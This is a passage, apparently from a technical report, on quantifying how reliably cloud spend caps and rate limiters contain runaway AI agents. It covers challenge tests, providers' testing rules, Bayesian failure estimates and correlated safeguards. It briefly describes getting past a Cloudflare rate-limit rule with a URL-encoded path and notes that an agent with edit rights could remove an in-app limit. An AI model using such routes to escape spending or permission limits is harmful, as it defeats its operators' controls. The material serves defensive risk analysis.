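Customers can run challenge tests within the provider's terms, but only the provider can inject faults into its own checker. Nobody outside Google, for example, can switch off the meter behind a Gemini spend cap. Customers can still inject faults into any part of the path that they run themselves. A business whose own software approves card purchases could make that software wait three seconds and see whether Stripe, which allows two, declines the purchase. A company that runs its own copy of Envoy could switch off the rate-limit service and count the requests that pass.

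### What providers' rules allow

Providers wrote their testing rules mainly to deter attackers and protect other customers, so it is often unclear whether the rules allow a customer to test a spend cap. The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) forbids attempts to use its services in a way "intended to avoid incurring fees or exceeding usage limits or quotas". Read literally, this forbids a challenge test of an AWS quota, though probably not of a budget the customer sets for itself. Yet the AWS service terms (AWS, 2026) let customers run benchmarks and evaluations, provided that anyone who publishes a result includes what others need to repeat it.

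AWS is stricter about tests that look like attacks. A March 2022 copy of AWS's *Penetration Testing* lists API Gateway among the services that customers may test but prohibits flooding an API with requests. A 2024 answer on AWS re:Post, its question-and-answer site, quotes guidance that customers may not assess the security of AWS services themselves, which would rule out attacking a checker to see how it fails. AWS does not support any customer security tests of Connect Customer, its contact-centre product.

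Results from AWS previews also stay private, because AWS treats what customers observe while testing a preview as AWS's confidential information. A company that measured how often budgets failed in the preview of AgentCore payments could use the figure internally but not publish it.

Google bans testing its cloud services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the customer's agreement expressly permits it, and may suspend customers who break the rule. According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers may run penetration tests (simulated attacks) on their own projects without telling Google, but the ban still applies. A customer whose agent makes ordinary requests until a cap stops it is using the cap as Google intended, and so has a stronger case that the test is allowed than someone who searches for ways around the cap.

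Microsoft comes closest to inviting challenge tests. Its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourages customers to set access policies in Intune, its device-management service, and test whether they hold. It also encourages load tests with traffic a business could normally expect, including surges, but bans denial-of-service tests and automated tests that generate a lot of traffic. In its summary of the rules for Azure, Microsoft warns that it may interrupt even a valid test. A tester could mistake the interruption for a limit that worked.

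In a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to circumvent rate limits or to "violate or circumvent Usage Limits". A test request that a hard limit blocks does not circumvent the limit, but one that gets through might count as a violation. With any of these providers, the customer should describe the planned test to the provider and get written permission, because a suspension could stop the company's real agents along with the test.

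### A procedure for a spend cap

In the earlier example, the cap is $500, the tolerated loss is $1,000 and the agent spends $20 a minute, so the cap works if it stops the agent within 25 minutes of the agent reaching it. To test this, the customer opens a separate billing account, so that a block does not interrupt real work, and gives a test project a $10 cap. A test agent then makes ordinary paid requests until the provider refuses them. The tester also needs a program that stops the agent 25 minutes after it reaches the cap, because otherwise the agent would keep spending if the cap failed.

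A small cap does not make the test cheap. At full speed, a 10-minute delay adds $200 to every trial:

| Test speed | One trial | 29 trials | Most that one trial can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a minute | $20 | $580 | $35 |
| $20 a minute | $210 | $6,090 | $510 |

The cheaper approach is to run most trials slowly, measure the delay in each and calculate what that delay would cost at full speed. Some trials still have to run at full speed, with as many agents in parallel as the company would use, because simultaneous requests can cause errors that one slow agent never triggers. The slow trials are good evidence about fast agents only if the delay is about the same at both speeds.

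For each trial, the tester should record:

- the date, region, model, speed and number of parallel agents;
- when the tester's own tally of costs reached the cap, since the provider's dashboard may lag;
- when the first refusal came, and its error code;
- any requests that succeeded after the first refusal;
- the final bill, checked several days later.

The error code matters because a new account often has its own low rate limit or spending ceiling. If one of those stops the agent, the trial hasn't tested the cap. A refusal well before $10 is a safe failure. If the requests stop on time but the bill comes to $60, either the billing is wrong or the cap missed some charges, and the tester should find out which before counting the trial.

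Google Cloud keeps a capped project blocked until the month ends or somebody lifts the cap, so it is easier to run the next trial in a new project. The tester should run trials in every region where the company's agents work, and repeat them after any known change, such as a new model or a new version of the cap. A few trials should start just after somebody lowers the cap, since a checker that still applies the old amount would fail only then.

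Permission checks cost far less to test. An agent can try to delete an empty database every day, and each refusal is free.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

Suppose that a cap has a PFD of p and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance that the cap holds in one trial is 1 − p, so the chance that it holds in all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest PFD that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

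(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper 95% confidence bound when no trial fails. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback call it very accurate when n is large. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons with more than 30 patients and no cases yet of a particular complication. With 29 trials, the shortcut gives 0.103 and the exact formula gives 0.098.

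| PFD to support | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 29 days |
| 0.01 | 299 | About 10 months |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 8 years |

The bound is an upper limit on the PFD, not an estimate of it. After 29 trials without a failure, the true PFD could be 0.05 or 0.0001, and the test can hardly distinguish the two. A fairly good cap can also fail the test. A cap with a PFD of 0.02 has a 44% chance of at least one failure in 29 trials. A tester who decides in advance to accept one failure needs 46 trials to support a PFD of 0.1.

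Restarting the count after a failure is fair only if someone has found the cause and removed it. With a provider's software, the customer usually cannot confirm either. Without that confirmation, the failed trial stays in the record.

An analyst cannot claim a failure probability below 0.1 for a limit without a safety rating, so 29 trials are enough for most purposes. Another 270 would only help to support a probability below 0.1.

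### Why 299 trials in an hour are not independent

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the formula works only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant. An automated test could try a permission check 299 times in an hour, but this may not be enough to support a PFD of 0.01, even if every trial passes. Trials in the same hour usually run with the same software version, settings and checker state, so they will probably all pass if the checker is working and all fail if it has failed open.

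A limit that breaks completely on one random day in twenty and works perfectly on the others has a PFD of 0.05. A tester who runs all 299 trials in one hour has a 95% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report a bound of 0.01, a fifth of the true value. Because the trials all fall on the same day, they amount to only one trial. Running one trial on each of 29 random days would give a 77% chance of catching the fault, and 59 days would raise it to 95%.

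The 299 trials still measure timing faults well if they reproduce the right conditions. These faults, such as a race between two payments, can affect any request. The analyst should record the hour of testing as many trials for timing faults and one trial for all other faults. A small burst of trials on each of 29 days tests for both kinds with about the same effort.

Even daily trials are not fully independent, because some faults last for months. OpenAI's hard limits were missing for at least about nine months. If a limit had worked in 29 daily trials in the month before such a withdrawal, those results would not have predicted it.

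### One user's test of three limiters

In May 2026, an engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, ran challenge tests on three rate limiters that run on Cloudflare Workers. A URL on the engineer's site called an expensive outside service on every request, so the engineer wanted to limit each visitor's IP address to 10 requests in 60 seconds. The engineer couldn't add a Cloudflare rate-limit rule because the site's plan allowed two and both were in use.

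The engineer first tested Cloudflare's built-in limiter for Workers, setting it to 10 requests a minute and sending 100 from one address in 10 seconds. An exact limiter would have refused 90, but this one refused only a few. Classmethod attributes the result to the separate local counts that Cloudflare warns about.

One burst doesn't show how the limiter handles a longer overrun. Cloudflare updates the local counts within seconds, so an agent that kept sending requests for an hour might get many more refusals than one that stopped after 10 seconds. A customer who could tolerate 1,000 extra requests would need a longer test.

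Next the engineer built a limiter with a Durable Object, which keeps one central count for each internet address, and stored that count in the object's working memory. The limiter worked correctly in a quick burst, allowing 10 requests and refusing the eleventh. Then the engineer sent five requests, waited 15 seconds and sent six more. All eleven went through in well under a minute. The count had been lost because Cloudflare can unload an idle object from memory after 10 seconds.

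Classmethod calculates that bursts of nine requests separated by such pauses would get 36 to 54 requests a minute through, four to five times the limit. An attacker could do this deliberately, but so could an agent by accident, because programmers often make software pause between retries. If the engineer had repeated only the quick burst, once a day for 299 days, every trial would have passed. The formula would then have supported a PFD of 0.01, even though the PFD against an agent that paused in this way would have been close to 1.

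The last version wrote the times of recent requests to permanent storage. It refused the eleventh request in a burst, kept its count through a 15-second pause and stopped counting requests once they were more than a minute old. Three trials without a failure rule out only a PFD above 0.63. The design is better evidence because the object handles requests one at a time, so it can't process a second request between reading the count and updating it, and the stored count survives when Cloudflare unloads the object.

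The engineer also found a way past the rule that decided which requests to count. The site's server treated several spellings of the address as the same page, including one in which a code (%2e) replaced a full stop. The rule matched only the exact text, so requests with the coded spelling reached the expensive service uncounted. Even a perfect counter would not have prevented this, because the failure was in the rule's scope. A challenge test should therefore vary the form of the agent's requests as well as their frequency.

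Classmethod eventually moved the limit into the site's own application and database. This solved the counting problem cheaply, but the company's own code now enforces the limit, so an agent with permission to change that application could remove it.

### Faults that a customer can inject

AWS sells the Fault Injection Service, a tool for causing failures in a controlled way. According to AWS, it can make a chosen share of a program's requests return one of three errors (internal error, service unavailable or too many requests) for between one minute and 12 hours. Only requests made under the IAM role the customer picks, which is the set of permissions the program runs under, get the errors. These three faults work only for EC2, which rents out computers.

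EC2 appears to the agent to be failing, but AWS's real permission and quota checks keep working normally, so the experiment cannot show whether they would let a forbidden request through if they broke. For services the tool does not cover, AWS suggests imitating a failure by selectively denying the program access. This also simulates a safe failure, and it relies on a working permission check.

Such experiments can still help estimate the number of demands. Suppose a company runs its agent 20 times while half of its requests return errors, and the agent starts a runaway loop in five of the runs. If it does so in only one of 20 ordinary runs, demands are about five times as likely during an outage, which gives a rough value of 5 for k. With so few runs, the true ratio could be much lower or higher, but without the experiment the analyst would have to guess k.

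The tool can also simulate AWS running out of computers in one location. If an agent reacts by ordering machines in a different region, it may no longer be limited by a quota that applies to only one region. The company would want to know that before giving the quota any credit.

A customer can test a limit more thoroughly if it built the limit itself. Some companies store a shared spending total in DynamoDB, an AWS database that can copy its contents between regions. The Fault Injection Service can pause the copying for some of these databases. If the totals in two regions then each include only that region's spending, agents may spend $200 on a $100 budget. Copying can continue for up to five minutes after the pause begins, so a shorter test might pass only because the copying never stopped.

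### What published fault-injection studies found

Researchers can break a whole cloud if they run it themselves. Several have used OpenStack, free software that companies install to run their own clouds. *Enhancing Failure Propagation Analysis in Cloud Computing Systems* (2019) describes 2,137 experiments in which the researchers made resources unavailable, delayed responses or corrupted values. In 1,432 of them (67%), the system returned an API error or a separate check found something wrong.

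The other 33% showed no effect, for example because nothing later in the experiment used the corrupted data. If a limit still works after a fault is injected, this does not prove that it can handle the fault, because the fault may never have reached the code that enforces the limit.

The separate checks matter because broken software does not always report an error. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) used them to catch cases where a fault had caused an error but OpenStack did not detect the problem or return an API error. A limit that fails open can go unnoticed in the same way. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019), another OpenStack study, cites a finding that most failures involved misleading messages or erratic behavior. It also warns that when large subsystems have to coordinate, a fault is less likely to stop the system cleanly and more likely to spread.

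These results don't give a rate for failing open, because the researchers counted API errors and damaged resources but did not separately count forbidden requests that succeeded. The 67% is the share of injected faults that caused some kind of failure, and many of those failures would have stopped an overspending agent.

A provider could easily adapt the method. After injecting each fault, its engineers would send one request that the limit should refuse. If 20 of 100 faults let the request through, f is about 0.2. With U = 0.001 and k = 10, as in the earlier example, p(open) would be 0.002. The injected faults would have to resemble real ones in kind and in how often each kind occurs. The engineers cannot estimate U this way, because they decide when to break the system.

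The 2023 study has another advantage over a customer's test. Its researchers reinstalled the cloud's management software and restored its database to its original state between experiments, so that one could not affect the next. A customer cannot reset a provider's billing system, so counts or cached answers left over from one trial may affect another. Using a new project for each trial reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

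### What a clean test can miss

A test account is usually newer and less active than the production account, may have a lower spending ceiling, and may pay list prices where the production account gets a discount. More importantly, somebody has just switched on the test account's cap, while an administrator may have lifted the production cap. Trials in a test account therefore provide no evidence about p(absent), and the analyst has to check the production settings separately.

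Some customers can avoid part of this problem by using real demands on the limit. If the company's agents reach a production cap every few weeks, the logs of those occasions are better evidence than a rehearsal, because they come from the real account, traffic and settings. If agents almost never reach a limit, there are no such logs to use, and the test account is the best substitute.

A more serious objection is that the provider can change the service. AWS reserves the right to apply upgrades and patches. It promises only reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance, and doesn't promise any notice of emergency work. It does promise 12 months' warning, with some exceptions, before it discontinues a material function of a generally available service. A company relying on a hard limit might get that warning if AWS withdrew the limit, but probably not if an update made the limit act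 five minutes slower.

Detecting a limit that stops working later requires regular trials, not more trials on the first day. Suppose an update silently disables a particular limit once every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year. The formula λT/2 then gives a PFD from this cause of about 0.02 with monthly tests and about 0.005 with weekly tests. With yearly tests it would be about 0.2, even if the customer ran 2,995 trials each time. After the first 29 trials, a single trial each week is therefore more useful than another large batch.

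Rare states are the hardest to test. If a checker fails open for 0.1% of the year, even 299 trials at random times have only a 26% chance of hitting one of those periods. The fault would hardly matter if real demands also arrived at random, because it would add only 0.001 to the PFD. But if demands are 50 times as likely while the checker is down, the fault adds 0.05, and the tests will probably have missed it.

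Testers can target some of these states. They can schedule trials just before and after midnight UTC, when some daily limits reset, and at the end of the month. When the provider's status page shows a problem, they can also send requests that the limit should refuse, but only a few, to avoid adding to the load. Waiting for outages is slow, and this method also misses faults that don't appear on a status page. The analyst should therefore keep p(open) as a separate term in the calculation, no matter how many ordinary trials the limit has passed.

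## Combining the evidence into one figure

Suppose a company's agent uses Google's Gemini models under a monthly spend cap of $500, and the company can tolerate total spending of up to $1,000. The agent enters a runaway loop twice a year. The company will accept one excessive loss in twenty years, or 0.05 a year, so it needs a PFD of 0.025 or lower from the cap alone. The company and its test results are invented, but the delay and the length of the fault come from real providers.

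| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loops | 2 a year, at $20 a minute | Assumed |
| Delay before the cap acts | 10 minutes | Google's estimate, not a guarantee |
| Batch jobs running at once | Less than $300 in total | Assumed company rule |
| Agent's credentials | One project, one service, no power to change the cap | Assumed, but easy to check |
| Response to a block | Somebody stops the agent before the monthly reset | Assumed |
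| Mistakes that leave the cap off | 1 a year, found by a weekly check | Assumed |
| Time the cap fails open | 12.8 hours a year | Borrowed from a fault at Cloudflare |
| Demands during such faults | No likelier than at other times | Assumed |
| Challenge tests | 300, all clean | Invented |
| Belief before testing | Average PFD of 0.1 for wrongful permits | Judgment |

### Checking the overshoot first

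The analyst checks the overshoot first because the rest of the work is pointless if the overshoot is too large. At $20 a minute, the 10-minute delay that Stephen and Babar gave adds $200 and brings the total to $700, as in the earlier example. The cap therefore passes with $300 to spare.

The spare $300 has to cover work that Google has not yet metered. According to a forum reply in *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, Google can register batch usage up to 10 minutes late, by which time a job may have finished and pushed a prepaid balance below zero. The company therefore keeps its batch jobs below $300 in total.

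Real overruns can come close to a margin like this one. David's project went €406.55 past its €600 cap, which a €500 margin would have covered but a €400 margin would not.

If the total had exceeded $1,000, the PFD would be 1 and the analyst would stop. This happens with a stolen key. At the $150 a minute that another Gemini user reported, spending reaches $2,000 before the cap acts, even if the cap works as intended. If thieves steal a key once in ten years, theft alone causes 0.1 losses a year, twice what the company will accept. The company needs a different safeguard against theft, so the rest of the estimate covers only runaway loops.

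### Adding the parts

The cap can still fail because somebody left it off, because it fails open, or because it wrongly permits spending while everything seems normal. The analyst adds the probabilities of these three failures, as in the five-part model. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the same rule for any chain of steps that must all succeed.

**Settings.** Once a year, somebody lifts the cap and forgets to restore it, or moves the project to another billing account, which deletes the cap. A weekly check finds the mistake after 3.5 days on average, so the cap is off for 3.5/365, or about 0.01, of the year. Spending outside the cap's scope adds nothing to this figure, but only because the agent's credentials cannot reach another project or service.

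Google does not publish how long its caps have failed open, so the analyst uses the longest estimate of how long Cloudflare's rate-limit fault of April 2026 lasted, 12.8 hours from notice to closure. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a fail-open fraction of 0.0015. This is the weakest number in the estimate because it comes from another company and another kind of limit. The true figure for Google could be zero or many times higher.

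For wrongful permits, the analyst starts from a failure probability of 0.1 and lowers it to 0.003 after 300 trials without a failure. A trial counts as a failure if the measured delay would have let a loop running at full speed spend more than $1,000, so this part of the estimate also includes unusually slow enforcement.

| Part | Before the trials | After 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong setting | 0.01 | 0.01 |
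| Fail-open time | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Wrongful permits | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.11 | 0.015 |

With two loops a year, a PFD of 0.015 gives 0.03 losses a year, which meets the company's target of 0.05. But many LOPA analysts use only powers of ten and would round 0.015 up to 0.1. The result would then be 0.2 losses a year, four times the target, and the company would have to add another safeguard.

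In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where failure data are scarce, with the assumptions written down beside them. That fits this case because most of the 0.015 comes from an assumed rate of human error and a fault at another company. Rounding to the nearest power of ten would give 0.01, but rounding up is safer because the most likely mistake is leaving out a cause of failure, which always makes the total too low.

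### How 300 clean trials turn 0.1 into 0.003

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next toss, even when the chance of heads is known. With a real coin, the chance of heads is also uncertain, but tossing it many times reduces that uncertainty. Similarly, trials of a spend cap cannot show whether it will hold next time, but they narrow the range of plausible PFDs.

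Bayesian updating does this with a formula. Before the trials, the analyst describes the plausible values of the PFD, p, with a curve called a prior. The one used here is Beta(1,9), whose height at each value of p is

9 × (1 − p)⁸

The mean of a Beta(a,b) curve is a/(a + b), so this one has a mean of 0.1. The curve is fairly cautious, since it leaves a 5% chance that the PFD is above 0.28.

If the PFD is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance:

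(1 − p)⁸ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = (1 − p)³⁰⁸

The result is a Beta(1,309) distribution, with a mean of 1/310, or about 0.003. The prior counts as ten imaginary trials with one failure, and adding the 300 real trials, none of which failed, gives one failure in 310. If one of the real trials had failed, the distribution would be Beta(2,308), with a mean of about 0.0065.

LOPA uses the mean PFD because the expected number of losses is the number of demands times the PFD, averaged over every PFD the analyst considers plausible. The mean doesn't show the spread, so the analyst should record next to the mean of 0.003 that there is a 5% chance the PFD for wrongful permits is above 0.0096.

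After this many trials, the choice of prior hardly matters. An analyst who began by treating every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end with 1/302, or 0.0033. After only ten clean trials, this analyst would estimate 0.083 and the first analyst 0.05, so the prior would still affect the estimate substantially.

The trials change only the part of the estimate that they test. The company ran them in a test account while Google's metering was working, so they don't change the settings and fail-open parts. An analyst who applied the prior and the trials to the whole PFD would report 0.003, a fifth of the correct total.

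For the same reason, more trials would be a poor use of money and time. Another 300 would lower the total only from 0.015 to about 0.013. The first 300 already cost about $6,000 at the slow spending rate of $1 a minute, and at one a day they take ten months, during which Google may change the software. A program that checks the cap's status every day through Google Cloud's interface for viewing and managing budgets would cut the settings part to 0.0014 and the total to about 0.006.

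### When demands come together

The estimate assumes that runaway loops are no more likely during a fault than at any other time. If a fault makes them ten times as likely, the fail-open part rises from 0.0015 to 0.015 and the total to about 0.028. Two loops a year then cause 0.056 losses a year, slightly more than the company will accept. The cap meets the target only if loops are less than about eight times as likely during a fault, and nobody has measured this ratio.

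Demands can also come in bursts when the provider has no fault, for instance after a bad update to the agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show how to detect this in a log. They reanalyzed 479 occasions on which test cars left self-driving mode, and compared the variance of the monthly counts with the variance expected if the events were independent. The variance was about twice the expected value for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI, but close to it for Cruise and Zoox. They therefore widened the standard errors by about 42% for Waymo and 73% for Pony AI. A company with a few years of agent logs could apply the same method to its runaway loops.

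An agent that reaches its cap every day needs a different calculation. If demands arrive at random, once a day on average, the chance that a 12.8-hour fault meets at least one is

1 − e^(−12.8/24) ≈ 0.41

As in other high-demand cases, the analyst should count failures per year instead of multiplying demands by the PFD, and then estimate the cost of each failure. In a chemical plant, a failed safeguard usually causes no further accidents after the first explosion, but a spend cap that stays broken can let through several runaway loops, and the company pays for all of them.

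King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula that covers both rare and frequent demands. With a dangerous failure rate λ, a demand rate D and a test interval T, the frequency of harmful events is

H = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

For small D this is nearly D × λT/2, the usual LOPA result. For large D it levels off at λ, the high-demand result. The formula for the 12.8-hour fault has the same form, with the length of the fault in place of T/2. In King's example, a pressure safeguard faces about 22 demands a year. The low-demand calculation gave a requirement of SIL 2, but the correct one showed that SIL 1 was enough. Using the low-demand result would have cost the plant money without making it unsafe.

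According to *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, the usual PFD formula is suitable only when demands come at most once a year and at most twice as often as tests. The example company has two loops a year, which breaks the first condition. But with a weekly check, King's formula and the simple product differ by only about 1%, so the PFD is still usable.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, note that the process industry's standard permits either measure when there is more than one demand a year, but gives no guidance on which to choose. They also recommend giving credit for successful responses to real demands as well as for scheduled tests. For a spend cap, each refusal logged in the production account would then count as a successful trial without requiring an extra test.

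### Two limits at one provider

A company that misses its target may look for a second limit. Google also puts a ceiling on each billing account of $250, $2,000 or at least $20,000, depending on the account's payment history. A $2,000 ceiling would not protect a company that can tolerate only $1,000. Suppose the company could tolerate $3,000 and Google did not raise the ceiling automatically. If the cap and the ceiling each had a PFD of 0.015, multiplying the two would give a combined PFD of about 0.0002, or one failure in more than 4,000 demands.

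That figure is far too good. Littlewood and Rushby warn that two safeguards with a PFD of 0.001 each do not make a pair with a PFD of one in a million, even when different teams built them, because some demands are harder than others for both. They give the correct formula as

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each safeguard fails on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far those chances rise and fall together. Take two caps that always stop a slow loop and never stop a fast one, and let one loop in ten be fast. Each cap has a PFD of 0.1, and the product is 0.01. But both caps fail on every fast loop, so the true figure is 0.1, and the covariance supplies the missing 0.09. Nothing has broken, and the two caps need not share any code.

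Limits at one provider usually share parts as well. Google Cloud uses the same cost estimates to enforce a cap and to send the warning emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of it. Suppose an employee reads those emails and misses one in ten. Multiplying 0.015 by 0.1 gives 0.0015 for the cap and the employee together. But if the usage data stop arriving or leave out some charges, the cap does not act and the employee gets no email. Only the settings part can be multiplied, provided that the emails still go out when the cap is off:

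0.0015 + 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0055

This is nearly four times the simple product, and it treats every wrongful permit as a metering fault, which is cautious.

When analysts cannot list the shared parts, they often assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures disables both. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of control equipment, gives the formula for a pair. If tests find every fault, it reduces to

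PFD of the pair ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

With λT/2 = 0.015 and β = 0.1, the pair has a PFD of about 0.0017, roughly eight times the product of the two individual PFDs. With β = 0.5 it is 0.0076. Even with β = 0 the result is a third higher than the product, because both limits are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. Nobody has published a β for spend limits. Without one, we can safely claim only that the two limits fail together no more often than the better one fails, which means counting them as one layer.

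Using two providers helps less than it seems to if they depend on the same things. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of two providers in the same region that use the same model and data source. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how strong such dependence can be by running 18,000 missions in which two agents worked in sequence, using either two copies of one model or two different models. With two copies, both agents failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the copies fail equally often, the second fails on about 95% of the missions on which the first does. A company that has one agent review another agent's purchases, with the same model behind both, might credit the reviewer with a PFD of 0.1 when the true figure is close to 1. Using a different model weakened the dependence significantly, but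 choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

Littlewood and Rushby do describe one arrangement in which multiplying is justified. It pairs a complex safeguard with one so simple that it may have no design faults. The PFD of the pair is then at most the PFD of the complex safeguard times the probability that the simple one has a fault. For example, the company could write a very short program, outside the agent's reach, that adds up the price of every request and refuses all requests once the total reaches $800. If there is a 5% chance that the program contains a fault, and Google's cap has a PFD of 0.1, the PFD of the pair is at most 0.005. The multiplication is valid because knowing that the program has a fault doesn't help predict whether Google's cap will fail on a particular demand. The bound covers only design faults, so the analyst still has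 to add the chance that somebody has switched the program off. The analyst's two estimates may also be wrong for the same reason, such as a misjudged spending rate.

### Where other papers get their probabilities

Recent papers on agent risk use numbers of very different quality, and readers can easily miss the difference once the numbers appear in a formula.

| Source | Figures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
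| *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* | Success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 | Illustrative, with published benchmarks as a guide |
| Karim and colleagues | Controls cut the chance of catastrophe by factors of 1.5 and 1.3 | Calculated from values that experts assigned |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Two copies of one model both fail on 90.0% of missions on which either fails | Measured, in the same-model part of 18,000 missions |

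*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* combines its numbers carefully, but the numbers themselves are less well supported. Each layer guards against a different danger, so all three have to work. The paper adds their failure probabilities to get an overall success rate of at least 0.77, without assuming that the layers fail independently. One input is a 0.90 success rate for catching out-of-scope requests. The paper cites a finding that language models missed 12% of these requests in ordinary use and 71% when somebody had disguised them, then assumes that a purpose-built checker would do somewhat better than the first figure. An analyst worried about attackers could use the same source to justify a far lower success rate.

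*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as moving between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. In its example of a warehouse robot, the controls reduce the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 0.77 to 0.51. In LOPA terms, this is like a safeguard with a PFD of 0.65. Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations with varied inputs, which show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions but not whether the assumptions are right. They intend the scores only for comparison and list calibration against real deployments as future work.

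Bhardwaj and colleagues used real measurements of a four-stage pipeline to calculate the success rate they could guarantee without assuming independence. It was only 0.25, and more data on which stages succeeded together raised it to 0.41. They also prove that fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse than using no model, because more data narrows the interval around a wrong answer.

Pan and colleagues propose that analysts should not multiply reliabilities without evidence of independence, or derive rates from incident stories that lack a count of exposure. These two rules would exclude many published figures. The spend cap estimate follows the first rule because it adds instead of multiplying. It does not fully follow the second, because it turns a single Cloudflare fault into a yearly rate, which is another reason to distrust the estimate's second digit.

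### The dispute over a default of 0.1

A cap should get 0.1 only after it passes checks of the overshoot and the settings, both of which are quick. The worked estimate rounds to 0.1, which matches the ceiling for systems without a safety rating. Many analysts would skip the arithmetic and write down 0.1, since it takes no effort and two analysts working separately will agree on it. But 0.1 is much too optimistic if somebody has lifted the cap or if a thief spends $150 a minute. An analyst who uses it without both checks is copying a number from a table, as the Buncefield studies did.

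A PFD of 1, which gives the limit no credit, is right when nobody has tested the limit or knows its delay. A stricter analyst would use it even after clean trials, because Google bills customers for overruns, does not guarantee the delay and can change the cap without asking, and OpenAI withdrew its hard limits while some customers still relied on them. But that would contradict the evidence, since a cap with a PFD of even 0.5 would pass ten independent trials only about once in a thousand attempts. People would also have little reason to check a cap every week if it counted for nothing in the analysis. If the company builds its own limit instead, that limit has no safety rating either.

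For now, the company should use 0.1 to decide whether it has enough safeguards, and the unrounded parts to decide what to improve. It would like to use 0.015, which would save it the cost of another safeguard. It can fairly argue that the ceiling is a convention from a standard that does not govern billing systems, and that few plants have tried a valve 300 times. But the trials support only 0.003 of the 0.015. The rest depends on guesses about human error and fail-open time, and a plausible amount of clustering puts the company over its target. The company would have a much better case for 0.015 with several years of its own records showing how often the cap was off and how the cap responded to real demands.

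### When the estimate expires

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an AI system is valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same, and that a change calls for new tests of whatever it affects. For a spend cap, different events spoil different parts of the estimate:

| Event | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a more expensive model, more parallel copies or larger batch jobs | Overshoot check |
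| The project moves to another billing account, or the agent gains access to another project or service | Settings |
| The provider changes how the cap counts, acts or fails | Fail-open time and trials |
| A trial fails, or a real loop overspends | Everything |

After a known change to the cap's software, a cautious analyst discards the old trials and returns to the Beta(1,9) prior. The total goes back to 0.11, so the analyst can no longer claim even 0.1 for the cap. Another 29 trials without a wrongful permit would lower the wrongful-permit part to 1/39, or 0.026, and the total to about 0.04.

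The estimate also needs an expiry date, because the 0.015 does not account for the provider changing the limit without notice. At the earlier example rate of one disabling update every two years, the chance that the cap no longer works grows by about 0.01 a week once the company stops testing, and the total passes 0.1 after about nine weeks. Weekly trials would keep the total near 0.02. Without continuing trials, an estimate should therefore expire after about two months.
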